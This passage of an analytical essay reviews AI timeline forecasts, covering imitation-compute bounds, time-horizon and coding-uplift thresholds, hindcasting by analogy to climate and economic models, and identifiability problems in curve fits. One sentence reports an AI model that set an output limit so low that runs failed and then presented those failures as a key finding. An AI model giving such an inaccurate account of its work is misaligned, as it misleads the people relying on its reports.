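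Barnett and Besiroglu offer the result, the compute needed for near-perfect imitation, as an upper bound on the compute needed for competence. They assume that indistinguishability implies competence, so if experts can't tell a model's papers from a scientist's, the model can do what the scientist does. But a model can be competent without imitating people, as when a Go program beats everyone alive with moves that no human would play. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, a post that presents the same method, states that it doesn't predict that companies will build transformative AI by copying people exactly.

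A date forecast needs a central estimate, however, so Epoch AI had to turn the upper bound into one. It judged that the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high. It then cut the number of orders of magnitude between each estimate and 10²⁵ FLOP to five sevenths of its original value, a fraction it chose by judgement. This lowers an estimate of 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP to about 6 × 10²⁸. Epoch AI also moved probability away from levels near or below 10²⁵ FLOP, because companies had already trained models on that scale without transforming the economy.

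The bound also depends on the choice of task. If transformative AI has to run a research programme for years, one paper is too short a test and the "upper" bound could be too low. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) gives a stricter test, in which a judge would need several papers to tell the model from a talented scientist. Requiring four papers instead of one multiplies the computation by about 8,000.

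Papers pose a further problem because they report experiments, and a model could learn to invent plausible results without being able to run the experiments. Barnett and Besiroglu give the judge tools and unlimited time, which would expose some invented results, but a judge who has to repeat the experiments is doing much more than reading the paper.

A reader who commented on the post objected to an earlier step. The floor E is the lowest loss that a given architecture can reach with a given training method and dataset. It need not equal the entropy of human text or have any connection to human-level ability. Barnett largely agreed but still thought the method improved on Biological Anchors.

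He has a case, because parts of this method can be tested now. Barnett and Besiroglu describe an experiment to measure S, in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it. They also suggest calculating the bound for noughts and crosses, chess and Go and comparing it with the computation that programs needed to master those games. A large mismatch would count against the whole approach. Even a close match would still not establish what length of text corresponds to transforming the economy, and they call any guess about that "extremely speculative".

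### How long a task counts as full automation

Time-horizon models use a measure that is easier to understand, but forecasters disagree even more about the threshold. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used the same code to forecast the same milestone, but one chose a threshold 80 times as long as the other's. The table gives their choices and two later ones by Daniel Kokotajlo, who works with Lifland at the AI Futures Project. All are 80% time horizons in working time.

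| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Median threshold | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Kokotajlo | Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | 3 years | |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | 1 year | |

Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need to manage six-month tasks if the tasks were typical of real work and the best engineers set the times. He put the equivalent at ten years on an extended version of METR's tests, with METR's way of timing people. The threshold therefore includes a factor of 20 for the difference between the test and the job, and that factor is also a guess. In December 2025 the forecast gained a disclaimer that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" because there isn't enough evidence to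 extrapolate conclusively.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he requires for full automation from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. This is reasonable in itself, since if an AI is more useful than expected for its time horizon, full automation probably needs a shorter horizon than he had thought. But the same update also added Opus 4.6 to the trend data and shortened the estimated doubling time, partly because new models had kept up the fast trend. One release thus brought the forecast forward twice, through the trend and through the threshold, and there is no measurement against which to check Kokotajlo's impression of it.

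In a January 2026 METR note, a main contributor to its time-horizon paper warned that a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can hand over every shorter task, because some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take longer to fix.

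The forecasters' thresholds are 80% horizons, which METR doesn't estimate independently. It fits a two-parameter curve to each AI's results, so an AI that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. Nobody can estimate a 99% horizon from the present tests, because that would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each band of task length.

It isn't clear what a horizon of months or years means. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human work that lasts for months involves other people. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the entire job alone. According to the note, there is no right answer, since METR has no tasks in which the AI goes back and forth with a person.

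The horizon also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve using a computer by sight. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, as of March 2026, the 50% horizon was between a month and several years on software work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas, roughly 20 times METR's figure. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, it estimates a horizon two or three times shorter than METR's. Jurkovic's 1.5 months falls inside the range for easily checked work, and AI companies still employed programmers. This doesn't refute him, because he meant an 80% horizon on tasks like METR's, but it does mean that an AI can be past a threshold on one reasonable set of coding tasks and far short of it on another.

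It may even be a mistake to look for a time horizon that corresponds to the milestone. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* points out that we don't usually measure human intelligence by the longest task a person can finish. Teenagers regularly write fan fiction longer than any Shakespeare play. If an AI could plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them as well as a person, its horizon might have no limit. By August 2026, the group had spent 16 months publishing forecasts that relied on such a number. That month, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They also cited the dispute over whether the trend curves upwards.

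### Coding speedup and revenue

The same update gave the AI Futures Model two more ways to set the threshold, and each forecaster now takes a weighted mixture of all three. The one they trust most uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus one, which they expect to double at regular intervals. With U₀ for today's uplift, U* for the uplift at the milestone and d for the doubling time:

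months to the Automated Coder = d × log₂((U* − 1) ÷ (U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The doubling time applies to the uplift minus 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028.

Uplift is much more closely connected to the milestone than task length is. Engineers who work 20 times faster need 5% of the time they used to, which is most of the way to a company that could do without them. People can reasonably argue for a threshold of 10 or 30 times instead, and the full model gives 32, but that changes the date by months. A forecast based on task length requires deciding how long a task the AI must be able to do, and the answer could be anywhere from a month of work to a millennium.

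Much of the uncertainty is now about current uplift, though. The table applies Kokotajlo's other two numbers to the uplift estimates he considered.

| Current uplift | Where it comes from | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | 6.6 | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | May 2028 |
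| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 2.7 | Autumn 2027 |

METR thinks its figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part in the study. Lifland and colleagues think Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Once we subtract one from each figure in the table, the highest is 75 times the lowest. That ratio is almost as large as the one between Jurkovic's threshold and Lifland's.

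I still think the change is an improvement, because people can time engineers with and without AI this year, but nobody can observe an Automated Coder yet. Exaggerating uplift by a constant factor also has a limited effect on the estimated doubling time. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, and if staff overstated the benefit threefold both times, uplift minus one still grew twelvefold.

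Getting uplift from 2 to 20 is harder. If people have to keep doing 10% of the coding work, uplift can never exceed 10, however fast the AI does the rest. The full AI Futures Model uses an S-curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can automate, with a ceiling above 100%. The stated reason is that a ceiling of exactly 100% would always leave some important coding tasks that people do better, which is unrealistic. That may well be right, but past data barely constrain the ceiling, as with the RE-Bench curve in the AI 2027 model, and here the ceiling determines whether the model ever reaches the milestone.

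Past revenue can't show how much the leading AI company will earn when the Automated Coder arrives, just as past horizons couldn't show how long a task that milestone requires. The forecasters fit the leading developer's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale that combines many benchmarks, and find that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. They then guess the company's revenue at the milestone. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

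All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which struck him because he had guessed the parameters without working out the results. He takes this agreement as some reason for more confidence, though it would be a stronger one if different people had set the thresholds. The update acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own uplift parameters. Their overall medians for the Automated Coder still ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland.

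### Benchmark scores and real work

The August version of the model also ties effective compute to the Epoch Capabilities Index, adding a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in training compute. This assumes that a single number can summarise AI ability. Epoch AI has tested how well its index matches real work by giving AI models jobs that its own staff do.

*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

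Meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't put the models 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier ones first. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two at the top of the index. None met the employee standard. If a milestone required doing Epoch AI's work, any threshold at or below those two models' index scores would therefore be too low.

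Which model looks closest to a milestone also depends on the kind of work tested. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found a similar split in Epoch AI's index, where GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software. For a milestone defined by coding, the overall score includes mathematical ability that may not bring the milestone any closer.

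Epoch AI's tasks have an advantage over the other measures because its staff can see when AI reaches the threshold for a particular job. They dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and they now partly automate that step in their daily work. If companies recorded which model first took over each task and that model's benchmark scores at the time, forecasters could compare their guesses about the thresholds for large jobs with real thresholds for small ones.

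## Running the model over the past

The milestone threshold in a timeline model lies beyond the range of existing data, but researchers have years of figures for most of the other quantities, such as spending on chips, the efficiency of algorithms and the length of tasks AI can do. Anyone can therefore start a model at an earlier date, run it up to the present and compare its output with what happened. Scientists call this a hindcast.

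Research on the falling cost of technologies uses hindcasts on a large scale. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) fits a model to the six years of costs before a past date, forecasts the years after it and records the errors. It repeats this for every possible date and many technologies, which yields a large collection of errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares such errors with those from artificial data that obey the model exactly, to see whether the real errors are bigger than chance would produce. Hindcasting is a harder test than fitting a curve to the record, because a flexible enough curve can pass close to every past point, but that doesn't help it forecast years left out of the fit.

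AI has only one history, so timeline modellers can't collect hundreds of forecast errors. Climate scientists also have only one record, but they have found ways to learn a lot from it.

### Fifty years of climate projections

A projection of global warming can go wrong because the modellers have the physics wrong, or because they misjudged how much carbon dioxide and other pollution people would emit. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) tried to separate these errors. They collected 17 projections from 1970 to 2001 and compared each with the warming that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. They left a 2007 projection out of the main analysis because ten years of temperatures were too few to tell a trend from natural variation.

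Ten of the 17 matched the observed warming to within the margin of error. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

Hausfather and colleagues then allowed for what people had actually emitted. Climate models respond to forcing, which is the change that greenhouse gases and other pollutants make to the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre. For each model, and for the real world, they calculated how much warming came with each unit of forcing:

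warming per doubling of CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Hausfather and colleagues divided the warming in each projection by its forcing, then multiplied by about 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, to get a result in degrees. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. This method doesn't require rerunning the old models because, if temperature rises in proportion to forcing, dividing by the forcing has much the same effect as replacing the assumed emissions with the real ones.

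The best-known case is a 1988 projection by James Hansen's team at NASA. Its middle scenario overestimated later warming by about 54%, and critics have cited this against climate models ever since. But the scenario's forcing (the change in Earth's energy balance that drives warming) also grew 27% faster than the real forcing, mostly because the team expected more methane and halocarbons (industrial gases that include refrigerants). Correcting for this leaves an excess of roughly 20%, which is within the margin of error, so most of the overestimate came from the assumed emissions.

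The correction can also lower a model's score. A 1970 projection by the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell scored 0.91 for its match with the temperature record, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change, but 0.41 for warming per unit of forcing. Several models of that era ignored the time the oceans take to warm up, which made them too sensitive. They also left out every pollutant except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small, and the two mistakes cancelled out. The average score for all the projections was 0.69 on both measures, so the correction raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

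*ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a set of tests for climate models, checks for cancelling errors more directly. One test uses the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, a brief disturbance that scientists measured well. A model whose errors cancel over a century of slow warming may still get the response to an eruption wrong.

Correcting the inputs this way works only if the assumed path resembles the real one. Hansen's model passed the second test with two of its three scenarios but failed with the low-emissions one, in which forcing stopped rising around 2000 and the simple ratio between temperature and forcing no longer held.

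### What a forecaster could have known

Running an old model on the real inputs is a good way to test its equations, but it exaggerates how well anyone could have forecast at the time. *Five year ahead prediction of Sea Surface Temperature in the Tropical Atlantic*, which compares climate models with simple statistical methods, calls this an "unfair and unrealistic advantage" for the climate models. The real inputs include volcanic eruptions, which nobody can predict, so the paper also repeats the comparison without them.

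A hindcast should also use only the data that forecasters had at the time, because governments keep revising their figures. *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) collects snapshots, called vintages, of American economic statistics as they stood in the middle of every quarter from November 1965. The official growth rate for the first quarter of 1977 was 5.2% in the May 1977 vintage, 9.6% in the February 1981 vintage and 5.0% in the May 2000 vintage.

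Stark and Croushore (2001), in *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, ran one simple forecasting method on each vintage of the data, always using the same span of years. Its growth forecasts for the last quarter of 1975 ranged from 4.89% to 10.68%, depending only on when the data were published. They warn that forecast errors can look "deceptively lower" when a researcher tests a method on revised data. In an earlier study they cite, the index of leading indicators predicted industrial production much worse with the figures available at the time than with revised ones. Economists had also chosen the index's components with hindsight.

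Figures for AI are less settled than figures for national income. Companies rarely say how much computation they used, and the efficiency of algorithms is even harder to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures the gain from a better algorithm by how many times more computation the older one would have needed to reach the same ability. Usually nobody has trained the older algorithm at that scale, so researchers must infer the gain from smaller experiments. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates of how long the computation needed for a given level of ability takes to halve. They are eight, six and seven and a half months, which correspond to gains of roughly three to four times a year. These estimates agree well, but none of them was available to a forecaster in 2020.

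The other safeguard is not to count data as a test if the modeller used them to set the model's parameters. Hausfather and colleagues point out that when climate modellers adjust uncertain parameters, they don't always do so independently of the historical record. Much of the appeal of old projections is that nobody in 1975 could have tuned a model to the temperatures of 2010.

For the successor to its AI 2027 model, the AI Futures Project had to choose how much easier each doubling of the time horizon should be than the one before. It settled on a median of 8%, partly because 30%, one of Lifland's intuitive estimates, fitted the past badly. This was a sensible use of the data. But because the project used METR's past measurements to choose the 8%, it can't also count the curve's agreement with them as a successful prediction.

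### Five years of data for Biological Anchors

Cotra published Biological Anchors in 2020, so she couldn't have tuned its forecast to later events. But the forecast is hard to compare with those events, because it gives only the probability that transformative AI has become affordable by a given year, whereas a climate model gives a temperature for every year that scientists can check alongside the forcing. The years since 2020 can test only the inputs to Biological Anchors and its lowest anchor, which AI training runs have arguably passed already.

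Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compared those inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025, drawing on a 2025 review of Davidson's model by John Crox. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, and it grew about 10.7 times. Alexander describes the distance from the AI of 2020 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. Dividing twelve by the logarithm of the growth rate gives the wait:

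at 3.6 times a year: 12 ÷ 0.556 = 21.6 years

at 10.7 times a year: 12 ÷ 1.029 = 11.7 years

Counting from 2020, the milestone moves from 2041 to 2031. Most of the change comes from algorithms, which improved about threefold a year, while Cotra had assumed about 1.3-fold. Correcting that assumption alone raises the yearly growth in effective compute from 3.6-fold to 8.3-fold and moves the milestone to 2033.

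The low figure for algorithms came mainly from one study, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much computation image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The best model of 2019 needed 1/44 as much as AlexNet, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months.

Cotra then assumed slower progress than the study had found, with a halving every two to three years. She gave two plausible reasons. Large groups of researchers had worked directly on narrow benchmarks like ImageNet, but they could not work directly on the cost of training a transformative AI, because nobody had trained one. Progress might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and that many readers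 would want to change the number.

Alexander says that later research found that the rate of algorithmic progress varies by a factor of ten with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and researchers had already found most of the big savings there, but they still had plenty of room to improve the most advanced models.

The study's halving every 16 months is a gain of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra lowered that to about 1.3, and the later estimate is 3. On a log scale, the study accounts for about 70% of the shortfall and Cotra's adjustment for about 30%.

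This also allows a rough version of the economists' real-time test. Cotra's long-run growth rates add up to 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, so twelve orders of magnitude would take 31 years. If she had used the 16-month figure without adjusting it, her total would have been about 0.50, and the same growth would have taken 24 years. The main evidence she had in 2020 would therefore have supported a date of around 2044, still 13 years later than the corrected one. There were some hints of faster progress, though, because Hernandez and Brown had found quicker gains in some language and game-playing systems, which resemble today's AI more than image classifiers do.

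Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who had two more years of data, expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. He noted that she had entered such growth rates as single values instead of ranges.

Her assumed growth in spending after 2025, about 1.4 times a year, may now be too low as well. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computation was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Those company-wide totals include experiments and serving customers, so they could grow faster than spending on any one training run.

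### Crox's rerun of Davidson's model

Besides comparing inputs, Crox put new numbers into Davidson's takeoff model and reran it. Before the change, the central scenario in the interactive version reached full automation of the economy in about 2040.

| Change to the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| New growth rates for computation and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| New estimate of how much AI can already automate | 2032 |
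| Both | Late 2028 |

Astral Codex Ten reports that Epoch AI's growth figures move the model's forecast to 2030. That date is Crox's average across central, aggressive and conservative scenarios, all of which change both the growth rates and the estimate of current automation. Changing the growth rates alone moves the forecast only about five years earlier, while changing the automation estimate alone moves it eight years earlier.

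The second change concerns the equations Davidson used to link effective compute to the share of tasks that AI can automate. In the original settings, full automation required 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and automating 1% of tasks required 10³⁰. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. Under the original settings, such systems should have automated much less than 1% of tasks, but Crox thought they could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. To match that estimate, he cut the requirement for full automation to 2 × 10³² FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude lower.

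Crox compared the automation that the model gives at a certain level of effective compute with the automation he believed was real at that level. This removes errors in the growth rates from the comparison, similar to what Hausfather and colleagues did when they divided warming by forcing. Crox had no equivalent of their thermometer records, though, and relied on his own judgement. He considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable and said it was hard to ground the number in data. His figure for effective compute was also rough, since he estimated the size of some models from the prices companies charged for using them. Because he used the 2.5% to reset the threshold, the new threshold's agreement with it doesn't test the model, and the 2028 date is a new forecast from a retuned model.

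Crox and Alexander also give different growth rates, although both use Epoch AI's data. The table applies all four rates to the same twelve orders of magnitude.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | What it describes | Years needed | Date, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Davidson's original settings, according to Crox | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 times | What Cotra and Davidson expected, according to Alexander | 21.6 | 2041 |
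| 10.7 times | Actual growth, according to Alexander | 11.7 | 2031 |
| 12 times | Actual growth, according to Crox | 11.1 | 2031 |

The two figures for actual growth both assume threefold progress in algorithms and differ only in physical computation. Crox started from Epoch AI's overall estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. Alexander multiplied separate estimates for spending, the price of computation and the length of training runs, and got 3.6-fold. Crox noticed that Epoch AI's estimates of 2.6-fold growth in spending and a 35% improvement in hardware multiply to about 3.5, whereas its headline figure was 4.6. The discrepancy changes the date by about half a year.

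The gap between the two figures for expected growth matters more and is harder to explain. Crox's 2.5 follows from the settings in Davidson's model, where physical computation grows about twofold a year and algorithms improve about 1.24-fold. Cotra's long-run rates also come to about 2.5, and growth at that pace covers twelve orders of magnitude by 2050, her published median. Alexander's 3.6 gives 2041, which nobody forecast. His figure may include the faster growth in spending that Cotra expected before 2025, or it may be a slip, because he also gives 3.6 for the actual growth of physical computation.

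If 2.5 is right, the estimates of algorithmic progress explain less of the models' error. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computation. But Davidson's settings had physical computation growing about twofold a year, when it actually grew four- or fivefold. In orders of magnitude, that error is about as large as the one for algorithms. For Cotra, algorithms account for a little over half of the shortfall. Either way, the models' growth rates were much too low, and correcting them brings the date forward by at least ten years.

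### The speed of research in 2022

The AI 2027 timelines model has outputs that people can compare with the past, including the boost that AI gives to the speed of AI research. titotal found the model's costliest bug by running the equation for that boost backwards to 2022. The published code calculated the boost to research on algorithms, m, like this:

m = m₀ × (m₁ ÷ m₀)^(p ÷ P)

Here m₀ is the boost at the start of the simulation, m₁ is the boost when the superhuman coder arrives, p is the progress made so far, and P is the total progress needed, both in months at the 2024 pace. The code then averaged m with 1, on the assumption that AI doesn't speed up the supply of computing power. titotal argued that 2025 is not a special date, so an equation that works forwards from it should also give sensible answers for earlier years, when p is negative.

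The problem appears with Lifland's parameters, where m₀ is 1.1, m₁ is 8.5 and P is 60 months. Going back 30 months of progress gives 1.1 ÷ √7.7, or about 0.4, and averaging that with 1 gives 0.7. titotal used Jurkovic's parameters and got about 0.6 for 2022, which means research then moved at about 60% of its 2024 pace. Further back, the result falls towards 0.5.

But Jurkovic had estimated that chatbots and coding assistants sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30% between 2022 and 2024. The equation implied a far larger change over about the same period. A boost below 1 also made no sense, because the boost compares research with AI to research without it, so a value below 1 would mean that researchers with no useful AI tools were slower than researchers with no AI tools.

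Adjusting the parameters wouldn't have solved the problem. titotal calculated that the boost at the superhuman coder milestone would have to be about 1.17 for the equation to give a boost of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 at the start of the simulation. That would have removed nearly all of the acceleration from the forecast.

The AI Futures Project replied that Lifland had meant to subtract one from the boost, apply the formula, and then add one back, because going from a 10% speedup to 20% should be about as hard as going from 20% to 40%. The two versions give the same boost at the start and end but differ in between. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the published code gave a boost of √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06, while the intended version gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. Extended into the past, the intended version approaches 1 and never drops below it.

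The project then compared the corrected equation with estimates from six people, including Lifland and Kokotajlo, of how much each generation of AI had sped up research. It set the boost to 1 for GPT-2, from 2019, and to 1.09 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. The curve did not match the estimates exactly but fell within their uncertainty. This is limited support, because the estimates are guesses and the project acknowledges that it has no measurements of the true values. The comparison shows that the model now matches its authors' beliefs about the past, which the original didn't.

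The same bug had affected how well the model reproduced METR's time horizons. In the original code, the steady exponential curve matched the past fairly well and the superexponential curve matched it badly. Correcting the bug reversed this. The exponential curve's doubling time was too short for the early years, but the bug made research in those years much too slow, and the two errors partly cancelled, as errors had in the climate models of the 1970s.

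The superexponential curve now fitted well. The AI Futures Project attributed this largely to luck, because it hadn't run the model backwards before publishing. If it had, it wrote, "we would have noticed and fixed the bug."

There is also a dispute about which past data to use. When titotal asked why a published graph of the time-horizon trend left out the two earliest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, the authors said that their horizons were too short to mean anything. titotal doubted this, because the graph included GPT-3.5, whose horizon was eight seconds, compared with two seconds for GPT-3. Adding the two models made the curve fit worse. The AI Futures Project still gives these early points little weight, partly because METR measured them on a different set of tasks, and it says that GPT-3's horizon should be about zero.

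That argument is reasonable, but anyone can find reasons to drop inconvenient data after seeing the fit. The argument would be more convincing if forecasters decided which models to include before running the hindcast.

The AI Futures Project considers hindcasts useful but doesn't want to follow them too closely. METR's trend has few points, combines three benchmarks with different properties, and could change direction. These are fair reasons to tolerate a moderate mismatch with the time-horizon record, but not a research speed of 0.6, which conflicted with the forecasters' own beliefs and could be rejected without any data.

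### Where the record stops

A hindcast is a weak test of an effect that has only just begun. In Davidson's model with Crox's numbers, AI adds little to the overall pace of research until it can do more than 80% of the work. Effective compute then grows by about ten orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation, compared with about five in the six years from 2022 to 2028. For the year-by-year scenarios, Crox left out the feedback from AI research until the last year or so before AGI because it made little difference earlier. The model would give nearly the same results for 2022 to 2025 with or without the feedback, so the record for those years can't show whether the model gives the feedback the right strength.

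Astral Codex Ten wrote in February 2026 that AI's contribution to its own improvement had barely begun to have effects. The METR estimate behind the AI Futures Project's November revision suggests that this may be changing, and hindcasts that include 2026 will have more data on those effects.

Better inputs don't help with the milestone threshold either. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the computation needed for AGI is the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Alexander thinks the choice of anchor matters less than the growth rate, and the faster growth partly supports him. Cotra's lowest and highest anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart. Covering that gap takes 33 years at her long-run growth rates, but less than 13 years at 10.7 times a year.

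Thirteen years is still a long time. If growth continued at the 2020–2025 pace, which chip supplies and budgets may not allow, AI would pass the short-horizon anchor in about 2029 but wouldn't reach the evolution anchor until about 2037. Every input recorded since 2020 would be the same whichever anchor is correct.

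## Why different models fit the same data

The problem that ended the hindcast of Biological Anchors was one of what statisticians call identifiability, which is whether the available data are enough to distinguish between different parameter values or different equations. More careful measurement doesn't always help, because two models can give the same values for everything that could have been measured so far and still make different predictions. Epidemiologists face this problem at the start of almost every outbreak.

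### What an early epidemic curve leaves open

The simplest epidemic model divides a population of N people into those still susceptible (S), those currently infectious (I), and those who have recovered or died. The number of infectious people changes at the rate

dI/dt = β·(S/N)·I − γ·I

Here β is the number of people each infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and γ is the rate at which people stop being infectious. At first nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and I grows exponentially at a rate of β − γ. Early case counts therefore reveal the difference between the two parameters. But the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, z, depends on their ratio:

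z = 1 − e^(−(β/γ)·z)

Suppose cases double every three and a half days, which means that β − γ is about 0.2. If people stay infectious for two days, γ is 0.5, β is 0.7 and about 51% of the population eventually catches the disease. If they stay infectious for ten days, γ is 0.1, β is 0.3 and the figure is 94%. The early curves are identical. To choose between the two estimates, epidemiologists need another kind of data, such as how long patients remain infectious.

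Roda, Varughese, Han and Li (2020), in *Why Is It Difficult to Accurately Predict the COVID-19 Epidemic?*, blamed this problem for much of the disagreement among early Wuhan forecasts, which modellers had calibrated on confirmed cases. Castro, Ares, Cuesta and Manrubia (2020), in *The Turning Point and End of an Expanding Epidemic Cannot Be Precisely Forecast*, fitted a model that included lockdowns to the Spanish outbreak. Even once new infections were slowing, they could not determine from the fit when the peak would come, or whether the lockdown was strict enough to produce one. The problem persisted with error-free simulated data, so better case reporting would not have solved it.

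The same difficulty affects any S-shaped curve. A logistic curve starts out as an exponential and levels off at a ceiling K. At height H, it is below that exponential by a fraction H ÷ K, so at 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below.

According to METR, the error bars on its time horizons have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. A logistic curve doesn't fall a factor of two below the exponential it initially follows until it is halfway to its ceiling. Several measurements together could reveal a smaller shortfall, but a slightly slower exponential would often fit them just as well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* doesn't fit a logistic curve to the trend, partly because small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings.

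### Two curves through eleven points

In June 2025 titotal fitted two curves to METR's 80% time horizons, of which there were then 11. Each curve has three adjustable parameters. With t in years from spring 2025 and H in minutes, they are roughly:

superexponential: H = 9.5 × (1 − t/4.6)^(−7.9)

"quadexp": H = 9.5 × 2^(2.17t + 0.1t²)

The superexponential is the AI 2027 curve with its numbers fitted to the data instead of guessed. Each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the last, so the curve reaches infinity on a fixed date, as the original does after 45 months. The quadexp also speeds up, but its doubling time never falls to zero. titotal found that the two fit the data almost equally well. The table shows what each formula gives.

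| Date | Superexponential | Quadexp |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2020 | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Spring 2023 | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Spring 2025 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| Spring 2026 | 66 minutes | 46 minutes |
| Spring 2027 | 15 hours | 4 hours |
| Spring 2028 | 680 hours | 27 hours |
| Spring 2029 | 800 working years | 200 hours |
| Start of 2030 | Infinite | About 4 working months |

The curves stay within about 12% of each other from 2020 to 2025. A year later they differ by a factor of 1.4, which is still within METR's error bars. By 2028 they differ by a factor of 25, which would be easy to detect, but the superexponential curve would already have passed Jurkovic's threshold for a superhuman coder.

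titotal then drew six curves, each with a story that someone could use to defend it, and endorsed none of them. The dates in the table are when each curve reaches the thresholds that Jurkovic and Lifland chose for a superhuman coder.

| Curve | Story | 250 hours (Jurkovic) | 20,000 hours (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
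| AI 2027 superexponential | Jurkovic's parameters, with the speedup from AI research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| New normal | The fast pace of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Growth has been speeding up gently since 2019 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend | The horizon keeps doubling every seven months | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Growth levels off at a horizon of ten hours | Never | Never |

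Some of these stories require leaving out data. For example, "the new normal" leaves out everything before the recent speedup, on the grounds that a new training method started a new trend. The ten-hour ceiling in "the last gasp" is arbitrary, as titotal says. In titotal's view, eleven points are too few for a curve with six or more parameters, and METR was right to fit a plain exponential.

### What the 2026 measurements rule out

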